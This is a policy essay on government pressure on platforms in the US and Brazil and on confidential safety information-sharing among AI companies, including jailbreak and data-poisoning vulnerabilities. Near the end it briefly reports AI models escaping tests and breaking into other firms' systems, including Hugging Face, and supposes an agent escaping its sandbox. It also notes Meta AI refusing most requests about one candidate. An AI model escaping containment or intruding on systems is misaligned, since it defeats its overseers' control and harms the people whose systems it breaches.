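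The amount is small for a company of Meta's size. Under the TSE's 2022 rules, a platform that ignored an order to remove one post could owe at least R$2.2 million on the first day, while Meta's daily fine for its conduct over seventeen instructions never exceeded R$1 million.

### A fine without a finding of bias

The fine punishes Meta for how it responded to the court's instructions. Bellizze stated that it had nothing to do with any intention to help a candidate, so it does not mean that Meta favoured Flávio Bolsonaro. To establish intent, the court would have needed strong evidence of what people at Meta meant to do, which this type of case could not supply.

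The coalition had sued under Brazil's summary procedure for complaints about campaigning. The procedure is fast because the complainant must bring the proof at the start, and the judge does not appoint experts or hear complex technical evidence. That works well enough for an illegal billboard or a false video, which the judge can look at. To find out why a recommendation system showed one candidate's posts to fewer people, someone would have to examine the system, its settings and probably the company's internal messages. Bellizze had only the documents in the file, including confidential ones, and most of the technical information came from Meta.

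Meta called the accusations false and unfounded, and its lawyers said that nobody had shown unequal treatment. It argued that the outside studies behind the claim of biased reach had not accounted for differences between the campaigns' digital strategies or for people watching the same video more than once. These objections are reasonable, since a campaign that posts better videos will reach more people without Meta's help, but they do not explain why Meta AI refused almost every request about one candidate.

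Richter reported that the TSE would keep investigating whether Meta had favoured anyone, with no date for a final decision. But the judgment partly upheld the coalition's claim and stated that this procedure could not establish intent, so fully settling that question would probably require a different kind of case.

The instructions seem to have helped before the vote. The coalition got its advertising account back, and Meta took steps to correct Meta AI. But the judges could not properly check much of what Meta told them, and they ruled on its compliance sixteen days after the run-off. Bellizze himself wrote that equal treatment of candidates requires effective ways to audit and inspect algorithms. The 2026 rules allow electoral courts to bring in university experts on AI and digital evidence, but these experts are of little use in a procedure that leaves no room for expert examination.

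## The case against government requests to platforms

Critics of jawboning (informal government pressure on companies) think requests are more dangerous than orders because they are harder to challenge. Meta could contest the instructions from Brazil's electoral court because they came in an order with reasons. When an official just emails a company about a post, the company has no order to contest, and the person who wrote the post may never learn about the email.

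### Why a request may not be voluntary

In his dissent in the US Supreme Court case *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), Justice Samuel Alito argued that social media companies are far more exposed to government pressure than newspapers, which a president cannot put out of business. The companies rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that shields them from lawsuits over what their users post. They are also vulnerable to antitrust cases, one of which Mark Zuckerberg has called a possible "existential" threat to Facebook, and they want American diplomats to help them against regulators abroad. A single user's post is worth almost nothing to a company by comparison, so the company has little reason to defend it against an official who dislikes it.

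Critics say that go-betweens make the problem worse because the First Amendment restrains the government but lets a university ask a platform for anything. If researchers deliver an agency's reports, the public sees only an academic project. Weingarten (2023) told a House hearing that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had led a public-private censorship effort of this kind.

Finally, critics argue that officials and platforms make mistakes. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that said COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory. One of its executives later explained that the company had been "under pressure from the administration and others". The FBI and the Department of Energy have since judged a laboratory leak the more likely origin, though nobody has settled the question.

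Wrongly suppressing a post does the most harm just before a vote, because restoring it later can't inform people who have already voted. A month before the 2020 election, several platforms suppressed a report about a laptop that had belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter, because they believed the story came from a Russian hacking operation. The FBI had warned them to expect such an operation. The laptop was genuine, and prosecutors later used it as evidence at Hunter Biden's trial.

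The usual reply is that the platforms had their own reasons to act. The majority in *Murthy* noted that Facebook announced wider rules on COVID-19 in early February 2021, before White House officials began contacting it, and that platforms told the White House several times that flagged posts didn't break their rules. Another reply is that officials must be free to persuade, though not to coerce, as the Knight First Amendment Institute argues in *Knight Institute Welcomes Supreme Court Decision in NRA v. Vullo*.

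The critics' two best examples show what can go wrong when officials press companies on disputed questions. Neither involves a false claim about how to vote, so they differ from a case in which a county clerk reports a post that gives the wrong closing time for the polls.

### How CISA forwarded reports

Until mid-2022, CISA forwarded reports of election falsehoods from local officials and others to the platforms, a practice it called "switchboarding". This service was useful to small election offices. CISA typically stated in its messages that it would take no action, "favorable or unfavorable", in response to the company's decision.

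The House Judiciary Committee (2023) saw switchboarding as censorship. In an August 2023 letter to Alejandro Mayorkas, then the homeland security secretary, the committee cited emails that the CISA official Brian Scully had sent to Twitter in the week before the 2020 vote. More seriously, the committee claimed that Kim Wyman, a former election adviser at CISA, had admitted that the agency moved switchboarding to the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit it funded, to evade a lawsuit by Missouri and Louisiana.

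The states sued on 5 May 2022 and CISA stopped forwarding reports soon afterwards. This timing is consistent with the accusation, but also with CISA simply becoming more cautious. If the committee is right about the motive, the change did nothing to protect speech, because reports would still have gone through a body that depended on CISA's funding, only without CISA's name on them.

CISA rejected the wider charge. Its executive director, Brandon Wales, said the agency had never "censored speech or facilitated censorship" and had acted on concerns from election officials of all parties, according to The Daily Wire's *Biden Administration Colluded With Big Tech To Censor Americans*.

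Critics make a similar accusation about the Election Integrity Partnership, the research coalition that flagged posts in 2020. The Washington Examiner's *Stanford researcher minimized DHS role for 2020 election 'censorship' group* alleges that the partnership worked with CISA to pressure platforms. It also alleges that Alex Stamos, who then ran the Stanford Internet Observatory, played this down when the committee interviewed him. The researchers reply that CISA did not found, fund or control the partnership, and that their own analysts chose what to flag.

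The partnership's records mostly support the researchers, whose own groups opened most of the tickets. But the CISA-funded Center for Internet Security filed most of the rest, and student interns at CISA came up with the idea for the project. The partnership carried some reports that started with public officials, though it was not a front for the agency. A platform employee reading one of those tickets had reason to think the government cared how the platform responded.

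### Missouri v. Biden and the question of standing

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users accused dozens of federal officials of pressuring platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. On 4 July 2023, Judge Terry Doughty granted an injunction in *Missouri v. Biden* (2023). It barred the White House, the FBI, CISA, the State Department and several health agencies from urging or encouraging platforms to remove protected speech, and from working with the Election Integrity Partnership for that purpose.

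The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals narrowed the injunction but agreed with much of the reasoning behind it. It found that the White House and the FBI had probably coerced the platforms. It held that CISA had "significantly encouraged" the platforms' decisions without coercing them, and that this was enough to make the government responsible.

On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. It decided only that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the personal stake needed for a federal court to hear their case. To get an order covering future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them because of a particular official's actions. In a footnote, the majority expressed no view on whether the Fifth Circuit had used the right test for government responsibility. The Court therefore did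 not decide whether CISA's forwarding was lawful.

Only one plaintiff, Jim Hoft, could have had standing to sue over elections. Hoft, who runs the news website The Gateway Pundit, cited an entry in a CISA spreadsheet of flagged posts. The US Supreme Court found that the entry showed the Election Integrity Partnership, not CISA, alerting Twitter to an unidentified article from his site. It did not show whether Twitter had taken any action on the article. CISA had also stopped forwarding reports by then, and the government told the Court that it would not resume for the 2024 election.

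The majority thought many of Doughty's factual findings were wrong. For instance, he had described a "streamlined process for censorship requests" at Twitter, but the record showed that a White House official had asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter had pointed the official to a portal for reporting similar cases.

Supporters of contact between officials and platforms welcomed the decision. EPIC's *SCOTUS Finds No Standing for Plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) described it as clearing the way for officials to tell platforms about misinformation campaigns that threaten elections. That was its practical effect, because the injunction was gone.

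But the decision also showed that critics are right to worry that an agency may never have to defend its requests on the merits if it keeps them private and stops making them once somebody sues. Although the record ran to more than 26,000 pages, the lower courts had not traced any single removal to a particular official's request. This was partly because the platforms often made their own decisions, and partly because users could not see who had asked for what, or when.

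### What counts as coercion

The best guide to the merits is *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), which the US Supreme Court had decided four weeks earlier. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she met executives from the insurance market Lloyd's and raised various breaches of insurance law, many unrelated to the NRA. She then allegedly said she would be less interested in pursuing those breaches if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to cut its ties.

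All nine justices held that these facts, if true, would violate the First Amendment. An official may criticise a view as forcefully as she likes and urge others to reject it, but she may not do something that, in context, people could reasonably understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The threat can be implicit, and an offer to overlook an offence counts too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA (Represented by the ACLU)* reproduces the Court's explanation that officials go after middlemen because middlemen tend to be "less invested in the speaker's message" than the speaker is, a description that fits social media companies fairly well.

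Several appeals courts use four factors to distinguish persuasion from coercion, according to the Congressional Research Service. These factors give very different results for CISA and the White House when applied to the record in *Murthy*.

| Factor | CISA forwarding an official's report | White House messages to Facebook in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice and tone | A report with a disclaimer | One email accused Facebook of "hiding the ball" |
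| Regulatory authority | None over social media companies | No direct power to fine, but influence over legislation and enforcement |
| Whether the company saw a threat | No clear evidence that it did | Facebook apologised and promised new policies |
| Mention of consequences | The disclaimer ruled them out | Officials were "considering our options"; in public they raised antitrust law and Section 230 |

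A court using these factors would probably clear CISA's forwarding and might well rule against the White House's campaign. Alito's dissent suggests this, because he based it entirely on the White House, the Surgeon General and Facebook's treatment of posts about COVID-19. The FBI is harder to classify because it sent platforms reports of false voting information much as CISA did, but it can also open a criminal investigation, so even a polite message from an agent puts some pressure on a platform.

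The four factors are not binding everywhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately in *Vullo* that courts should simply ask whether someone could reasonably understand the conduct as a threat.

The NRA won on the principle but got no damages from Vullo. When the case returned to the Second Circuit, the court granted her qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless the law was already clear (Mealey's, *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program*, 2025). The Supreme Court refused to hear the NRA's second appeal on 23 February 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*). Plaintiffs may therefore lack standing to stop future pressure, and immunity may prevent them from getting compensation for past pressure. This makes safeguards that operate before or during a request more useful than the prospect of a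 lawsuit years later.

### How the Missouri case ended

After *Murthy*, the Missouri case returned to Doughty, who allowed the plaintiffs to look for more evidence that they had standing. The government changed its position under President Trump, who signed an executive order on 20 January 2025 accusing the Biden administration of censorship. The parties settled on 23 March 2026. Doughty signed the agreement, according to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* (2026).

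The *Consent Decree* of the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana binds the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA for ten years. They may not threaten social media companies with legal, regulatory or economic punishment for leaving up protected speech, or "unilaterally direct or veto" moderation decisions. They may still give companies information "that the companies are free to use as they wish" and say publicly that a post is wrong. CISA could therefore still forward the Alder County clerk's report with its old disclaimer attached.

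The injunction is narrower than the headlines about it suggested:

- It covers only Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube, so TikTok and Telegram fall outside it.
- It protects only the plaintiffs' own accounts, including those of Missouri and Louisiana officials acting in that role.
- It does not bind the White House or the FBI, although the harshest messages in the case came from the White House.
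- Plaintiffs must give an agency 15 business days to fix a violation before going to court. The judge can then only order the agency to withdraw the offending statement and declare it void. A violation in the last two weeks before an election would go uncorrected until after the vote.

The decree attributes the claims of censorship by the Biden administration to the plaintiffs and to Trump's order, and the parties agreed that it is not an admission about any disputed fact unless it explicitly says so. The Missouri Attorney General's Office nonetheless states that the decree "acknowledges" this censorship. The Louisiana Attorney General's Office's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* correctly says that the state can now enforce the decree against the federal government, though only within the decree's limits.

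Eugene Volokh, a law professor who advises a group that represented two of the plaintiffs, thought the terms mostly followed *Vullo*. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Trump Administration Agrees to Consent Decree in Missouri v. Biden* (2026), he wondered only whether the ban on threatening an "economic government sanction" went slightly further. On his reading, the decree added little to the protection the plaintiffs already had under the Constitution.

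The settlement also did not test the evidence. The defendants reported to a president who already agreed with the plaintiffs, and two of the original plaintiffs had left the case to take senior posts in the health agencies they were suing. In May 2026 the administration settled a related suit, *Berenson v. Biden*, as the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Lawsuit* (2026) announced. No court has yet given a final ruling on whether forwarding election reports to platforms is lawful.

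### The closing of the American channels

By the time the parties settled, most of the channels they had fought over no longer existed. The Stanford Internet Observatory's election work ended in 2024. Stamos had stepped down as director the year before, and Stanford did not renew the contract of Renée DiResta, its research manager. The lawsuits and congressional inquiries had reportedly cost the university millions of dollars. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory because of outside pressure, blamed funding problems and said that its child safety work would continue. Even if that is the whole explanation, other universities could see that running such a project might bring them similar lawsuits, inquiries and expenses. The University of Washington group kept studying election rumours in 2024, but the partnership did not return.

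The federal government closed its own channels in early 2025. The FBI disbanded its task force on foreign influence. CISA put on leave staff who had worked on election falsehoods, paused its election security work for a review, and stopped funding the Center for Internet Security's information-sharing centre for election offices. Kristi Noem, the incoming homeland security secretary, had told senators that CISA had strayed far from its mission by getting involved in misinformation.

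That is a reasonable complaint about switchboarding, but it does not explain the size of the cuts. The centre mainly helped election offices with cybersecurity, circulating warnings about attacks and monitoring their networks. Hardly any of that work involved speech. But the same staff and inbox had handled both jobs, so when politicians turned against switchboarding, election offices lost the cybersecurity help as well.

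The change of government gives critics of the old channels a good argument, although supporters say the cuts left voters less protected. In House testimony, Marsden (2026) said of election falsehoods that "the lies and conspiracies are coming from inside the White House". Anyone who agrees has reason to hesitate before rebuilding a private channel from federal agencies to platforms, because the officials using it would work for that White House.

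### Brazil's judge on both ends of the request

In Brazil, the most serious evidence of informal requests concerns the Supreme Court's use of the electoral court (TSE). Alexandre de Moraes became president of the TSE in August 2022 while continuing to run criminal inquiries at the Supreme Court into false news and "digital militias". On 13 August 2024 the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo began publishing messages among his aides from August 2022 to May 2023. According to Brasil de Fato's summary of the coverage, Moraes had informally asked the TSE's disinformation unit over WhatsApp to prepare reports on particular allies of Jair Bolsonaro. The unit's reports went into the false news inquiry, and Moraes used at least some of them to justify cancelling passports, blocking social media accounts and summoning people for questioning.

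Later articles suggested that the unit had been used for matters far removed from elections. A Folha headline in TRF1's *Clipping* (2024), a federal court's press digest, was about the unit's use against Bolsonaro supporters who had insulted Supreme Court judges in New York. According to Crusoé's *Vaza Toga*, Folha also reported that a police officer in Moraes's office had asked the unit's head, Eduardo Tagliaferro, to look up a worker's criminal record.

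Tagliaferro has since accused Moraes of having a document backdated. According to Itabira Online, Tagliaferro presented file data that gave a creation date of 28 August 2022 for a report dated 22 August in the case file. He said the backdating was meant to hide that police had searched people's property based only on a news article.

Moraes's office replied that all the procedures were "official, regular and duly documented" (Congresso em Foco, 2024). At the Supreme Court's next session, his fellow justices and the prosecutor-general, Paulo Gonet, said he had done nothing illegal (Correio Braziliense, 2024). They argue that the TSE's police power lets it compile reports on unlawful activity and pass them to investigators. Moraes added that writing himself a formal letter would have been absurd, since as president of the TSE he could order the reports anyway.

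He may be right about the law, but his answer also shows why the arrangement was risky. When one institution formally asks another for information, someone has to write down the reason and someone else can refuse. Here the same man was responsible for both the request and the reply. Voters knew the unit as a defence against election falsehoods, but it had begun supplying material for criminal cases, and people who reported posts to the TSE had no way of knowing that.

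Moraes's handling of the leak repeated the problem. He asked for an inquiry, according to Correio Braziliense (2024), and when Tagliaferro declined to hand over his phone, Moraes ordered the police to seize it. A Folha editorial reprinted by TRF1 objected that he was acting as interested party, police chief and judge in the same case. The Procuradoria-Geral da República (2024), Gonet's office, supported the search, arguing that someone had leaked the messages selectively to discredit ongoing investigations.

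The evidence has weaknesses. Tagliaferro had lost his TSE post in May 2023, on the day he was arrested for domestic violence, and Bolsonaro's allies in the Senate immediately used the articles to campaign for Moraes's impeachment. According to the Senado Federal, only Tagliaferro agreed to appear at a Senate committee hearing on related allegations. The senators had also invited two judges, one of them a former aide to Moraes, but neither confirmed. The messages and the denials are public, but so far there has been no independent finding about either.

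Critics also object that Brazilian electoral judges can use their police power on their own initiative, so the same body that spots a post also rules against it. The courts answer that campaigns are too short for judges to wait for a lawsuit and that users can appeal. TSE precedent bars electoral judges from opening a case on their own initiative to fine someone for unlawful campaigning.

Secrecy is harder to defend. In April 2024 the House Judiciary Committee published confidential Brazilian orders that it had obtained from X by subpoena. Many of them told the company to block accounts but did not explain why. Brazil's Supreme Court replied that the published documents were only the notices sent to the company, and that the people affected could read the separate, reasoned decisions. That access may be enough for a lawyer who knows which case to ask about, but it is less helpful to a user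 whose account has been blocked and whose platform cannot say what the order was based on.

### Washington's action against foreign officials

The Trump administration has also acted against foreigners in this dispute. In July 2025 the State Department revoked Moraes's US visa, and the Treasury imposed sanctions on him meant for human rights abusers, accusing him of arbitrary detentions and of suppressing free expression. The Treasury lifted the sanctions that December. The same month, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States: Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four leaders of groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

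The administration argues that a European regulator or a Brazilian judge can affect what someone in Ohio is able to post, because global companies often apply one set of moderation rules everywhere. Brazil's government described the measures against Moraes as interference in its courts, and the European Commission replied that the EU has the right to regulate companies that operate in its market.

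The action against the campaigners is hard to reconcile with the principle in *Vullo*. Unlike Moraes, who can issue binding orders, they had no power to make a platform do anything. Two of them run HateAid, a German organisation whose work includes flagging illegal posts to platforms. The US government punished them largely for what they had published and what they had asked companies to do, and other groups that flag posts will have noticed.

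### Safeguards both sides could accept

Much of this dispute is about requests that the public could not see, so the most useful safeguard is to publish them. Each entry in a public log could list the sender, the time, the post, the reason and the platform's response. In Alder County, one entry could record the flag sent at 2:50 p.m. and how each of the three platforms responded. Officials could delay publishing entries that contain personal data or would help someone running a phishing site. In *Murthy*, a log like this would have given the plaintiffs the dates and names they lacked, and CISA could have used it to show every request that a platform had turned down.

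Publishing requests also discourages bad ones. The justices observed in *Vullo* that voters can hold officials to account for public statements, but that elections are a poor check on private threats. The reason reportedly given for one EU flag in 2024 was "Propaganda for Călin Georgescu", which few flaggers would write if they expected the public to read it.

Government bodies should also send flags and orders through separate channels, as the TSE's 2026 agreement with Google provides, so that the platform always knows whether it may refuse. CISA's disclaimer had the same purpose, but a disclaimer is not very convincing from a body that can prosecute or fine the company. A stricter rule would let only bodies without such powers send flags, and require prosecutors and regulators to use a formal order or say nothing. Under that rule, the Alder County clerk could still flag the false notice,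 but the FBI could not. Moraes's two jobs would also have broken the rule, because it would have required different people to send and receive a request from the Supreme Court to the TSE.

The platform should also tell the person who wrote the post what it did, whether a public body had asked it to act, and how to appeal. Appeals during an election have to be very fast. If a platform wrongly removes a post about polling hours at 3 p.m. on election day and restores it the following week, the appeal has come too late to help voters, so a reviewer would have to be on duty until the polls close. Brazil's 2026 rules already require notice and an appeal, but only for removals of certain kinds of paid promotion.

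Finally, someone who neither sent nor ruled on the flags should review a sample of them after the vote, including some that platforms rejected. To settle a charge of political bias like the one in Hungary, the reviewer would also need to see the posts that flaggers chose not to flag.

These measures would not satisfy people who believe that government should never contact a platform about lawful speech. Narrowing the scope of requests might persuade some of them. An election office can prove when its polls close, and few critics would defend misleading voters about that. But most of the Election Integrity Partnership's tickets in 2020 concerned claims that discredited the result. Officials who want to keep a channel for reporting false claims about voting procedures may have to stop using it for claims about the result, and answer those in public under their own names.

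## The case for confidential sharing among AI companies

A public log suits requests to remove posts, because the posts were already public and their authors want to know who complained. Information about AI risks is often more dangerous to publish. If a company discovers a prompt that makes its chatbot explain how to grow a deadly pathogen, it can't post the prompt online to show how well it handled the problem, but it can tell the few other companies whose models may have the same weakness.

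Supporters of confidential sharing look to cybersecurity, where companies have long exchanged warnings about attacks in closed groups. The election partnerships needed observers everywhere because a false polling notice could appear in any county. But only a few companies train frontier models, and each can start fixing its own model as soon as it hears about a flaw.

Confidentiality also matters because an AI company that explains how its safeguards failed gives its rivals a selling point and gives regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the largest US developers, argues that sharing soon loses its value if participants expect it to lead to penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. This is plausible, but it also suits companies that would rather keep bad news private.

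### Six companies and three kinds of information

The Forum started in July 2023 with instructions to build secure channels among companies, governments and other interested groups. Its staff and the members' lawyers later spent about a year settling what rivals could tell each other. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported in March 2025 that every member had signed. The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

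- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that let someone get around a model's safeguards or corrupt the model. They include jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in the training data).
- **Threats** are attempts to break into a model or tamper with it, including who might be responsible and what methods they use.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

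A company that receives such information may use it only for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. These include testing its own models, improving its monitoring, building defences against a known attack, and creating synthetic training data to close a known safety gap.

Incident response is one of the nine purposes on the Forum's list, but it covers only preparing better plans in advance. None of the purposes clearly covers warning an outsider. If Google learned from Anthropic about a flaw that also endangered hospitals, the list does not make clear whether Google could tell the hospitals.

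The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has not publicly explained how. Before the agreement, it tested sharing with material that members were publishing anyway. It arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic had found and about OpenAI's reports on misuse.

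### Results that outsiders cannot check

In its February 2026 progress update, the Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, questions about biology or hacking that could come from a researcher or an attacker. By May it credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

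These results may well be real, but the Forum gave no examples that outsiders could examine. It did not say how many warnings the members had sent, how long they took to arrive, which flaws anyone had fixed, or whether all six companies contributed. The Election Integrity Partnership, by contrast, published enough about its tickets for outsiders to judge its results.

The Forum has also been slow to grow. In February 2026 it planned to try sharing with other frontier AI companies and to add channels that included governments as needed. In June its executive director told Congress that all six members were party to the agreement, and described the developers' contacts with the US government as separate arrangements made by individual companies (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). These include voluntary channels with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's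 AI testing body.

In September, the Frontier Model Forum's news list had no entries after the February update and included no new signatories. As far as the public could tell, xAI and the Chinese developers were therefore outside the exchange. The list also had no information on whether OpenAI had used the exchange to warn the other members after its models broke into Hugging Face in July.

### What competitors may tell one another

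Antitrust law exists to police conduct such as private meetings among six competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Federal agencies, states and private parties can all sue.

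Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applied these rules to the ways AI companies might work together.

| What the companies do | Likely position in US law |
|---|---|
| Test each other's models for dangerous behaviour | Probably lawful |
| Tell each other about incidents and near misses | Probably lawful |
| Pause development, each deciding alone | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
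| Pause because a law requires it | Lawful |
| Promise to pause whenever a shared auditor finds that any member's model has failed a safety test | Uncertain; independent, objective tests would help |
| Sign a contract to pause together | Considerable risk, because a court could see it as an agreement to limit supply |
| Exchange release dates or pricing plans | Risky, because it helps rivals coordinate |
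| Set a minimum price for safer models, or divide up the customers | Illegal, whatever the motive |

Suppose an AI agent escapes its sandbox through a bug in widely used software. Its developer can probably tell five rivals about the bug without much legal risk. If the developer also tells them it will delay its next model until March, it has given them useful commercial information. If all six then agree to wait until March, a court might treat them as a cartel holding back products, even if their safety concerns were sincere.

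Antitrust law is therefore a small obstacle to the exchange the Forum already runs, but a larger one to the joint action a very serious incident might require.

Felstead concedes that genuine safety work might not break the law at all, and thinks courts would probably uphold most of it. The trouble is that a company may give up on a useful exchange because it fears the cost of proving this. He suggests several ways to reduce the uncertainty:

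- Congress could widen a 1993 law on joint research. The law makes courts judge research ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government can avoid paying triple damages. It does not protect agreements to restrict output, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for safety pauses, with a time limit and a transparent process that others could review.
- Congress could copy the antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers exchanges about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a version for the risks of frontier models.
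- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. The old guidelines offered safe zones, for example to groups with no more than 20% of a market, which would be little use to the biggest AI companies. New ones could protect safety research specifically.
- A company could ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. The department might say that it does not intend to sue, that it does, or that it would rather not say.

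The exemption would give the strongest protection, but Congress would have to pass it. The measures that need no legislation are weaker, because guidelines do not bind private plaintiffs and a new administration can change the policy. Even a favourable letter from the Justice Department states only its current intentions.

A broad exemption would risk letting companies use safety meetings to discuss business. The Law Reform Institute's proposal would deal with this by letting the government ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise allow. The government would still need to find out what the companies had discussed.

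More than a year after the agreement, Meserole was still asking for clearer guidance on antitrust, export controls, and when information that companies volunteer to the government might become public. His requests are reasonable, but the six companies signed and used their agreement without this guidance, so legal uncertainty does not explain why the public knows so little about the results.

### An exchange with deadlines

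Companies with less control over frontier models, but more reason to worry about being attacked by one, made a rival proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance formed on 27 July 2026 and includes more than 100 technology companies and other organisations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). Hugging Face had disclosed its breach eleven days earlier.

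An alliance working group then drafted the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published the draft for comment. Hugging Face, Cisco, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write it.

SAFE would collect reports of AI security incidents, pass information to affected organisations, look for patterns and publish advice. Its members would have to meet three deadlines, as Channel Dive reported:

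- 72 hours to tell customers about a "credible" exposure of data;
- four business days to report an incident to the exchange;
- 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints.

The Forum has published no deadlines for its own exchange and promises no public report on individual incidents. SAFE would keep operational details confidential at first but give outsiders a report within a month, unless a company relied on the exceptions. Those exceptions are broad enough that a company facing a lawsuit could probably find a legal reason to delay for much longer.

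SAFE would also be too slow to help contain most incidents, though its deadlines make more sense for learning from them. If a company discovered an escaped agent on a Friday, its report to the exchange would not be due until the following Thursday.

The larger problem is that neither the alliance nor the Forum includes all the companies that need to hear from each other. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems, belong to the Forum but not to the alliance. Hugging Face does not belong to the Forum.

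OpenAI has at least accepted that the Forum has too few members for some purposes. It joined more than 130 companies in calling for a coordinated effort to help organisations respond to AI-enabled security threats, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI showed how companies might handle a discovery too dangerous to publish in full. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The discovery raised the same questions as an AI incident about whom to tell and when, although it was not an incident in the usual sense because nothing had escaped or broken down.

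The companies told the US government before they told the public. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

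Three days later the companies issued a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. They said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name any affected algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop similar attacks.

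The companies had a good case for withholding the method. An attacker who knew it might have been able to use it before banks and websites could change their systems. Defenders didn't need it, because replacement standards without the weakness already existed. The companies could tell people what to do without explaining how to carry out an attack. They also followed their own advice and moved up their switch to the first half of 2027.

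But the partial warning had costs. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described the disclosure as "messy and confusing". Some people online feared that attackers would be able to break into banks within days or weeks. Others confused the secret findings with two papers Anthropic had just published on a different kind of cryptography. According to Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts had to explain that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

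The people best placed to calm everyone down often could not speak. Soghoian (2026) wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understood it, those who knew the details were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they talked. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is responsible for civilian cryptography standards, posted one short statement late on 3 December. The statement named no algorithms, and NIST did not link to it from its home page.

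The secrecy also makes the companies' conduct hard to judge. They said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't confirm this without knowing when the companies found them. The companies could disclose those dates once more systems have switched, without revealing the method.

The companies did not describe any role for the Frontier Model Forum. They mentioned direct contact with the government, which is closer to the separate channels that Meserole described than to the Forum's six-company exchange.

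### The PHP leak

Two months earlier, a much more ordinary secret had come out too soon. The developers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, were preparing to fix two critical flaws. One of them let an attacker run commands on some web servers without a password. As is normal in cybersecurity, the people who knew had agreed to an embargo, under which they would keep quiet until a set date so that a fix could be ready.

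Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, gives this timeline for the more serious flaw:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 August | The team opened a confidential advisory |
| 25 September | Developers proposed a fix |
| 18 October | They finished the fix, which changed 390 files |
| 20 October | Word leaked, and the team gave public notice of the coming release |
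| 21 October | PHP released the fix, a day early |

An anonymous post on Hacker News, a technology forum, disappeared quickly, but screenshots had already spread. A picture of a tool for exploiting the flaws also leaked. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, while noting that "we were all supposed to wait until Thursday".

The leaked accounts were right about how serious the problem was but often wrong about what to do. The most widely repeated advice was to turn off a setting that affected only one of the two flaws, so anyone who relied on it would have remained exposed to the other. The confusion over cryptography had also made people worry, but here they were acting on bad instructions as well.

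Another company, Chainguard, gave its customers fixes before the embargo ended. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026) replied in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the reports did not hold up and that releasing the fixes early was the wrong decision.

The answer depends on whether attackers already knew. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the first attempts came on 17 October, before the leak and four days before the release. If so, the embargo was by then keeping website owners from learning about the flaw while at least one attacker was trying to exploit it. Otherwise, Chainguard put everyone else at risk to benefit its own customers. An embargo needs a rule for ending early and someone with the authority to apply it, or each member will decide for itself when to end it.

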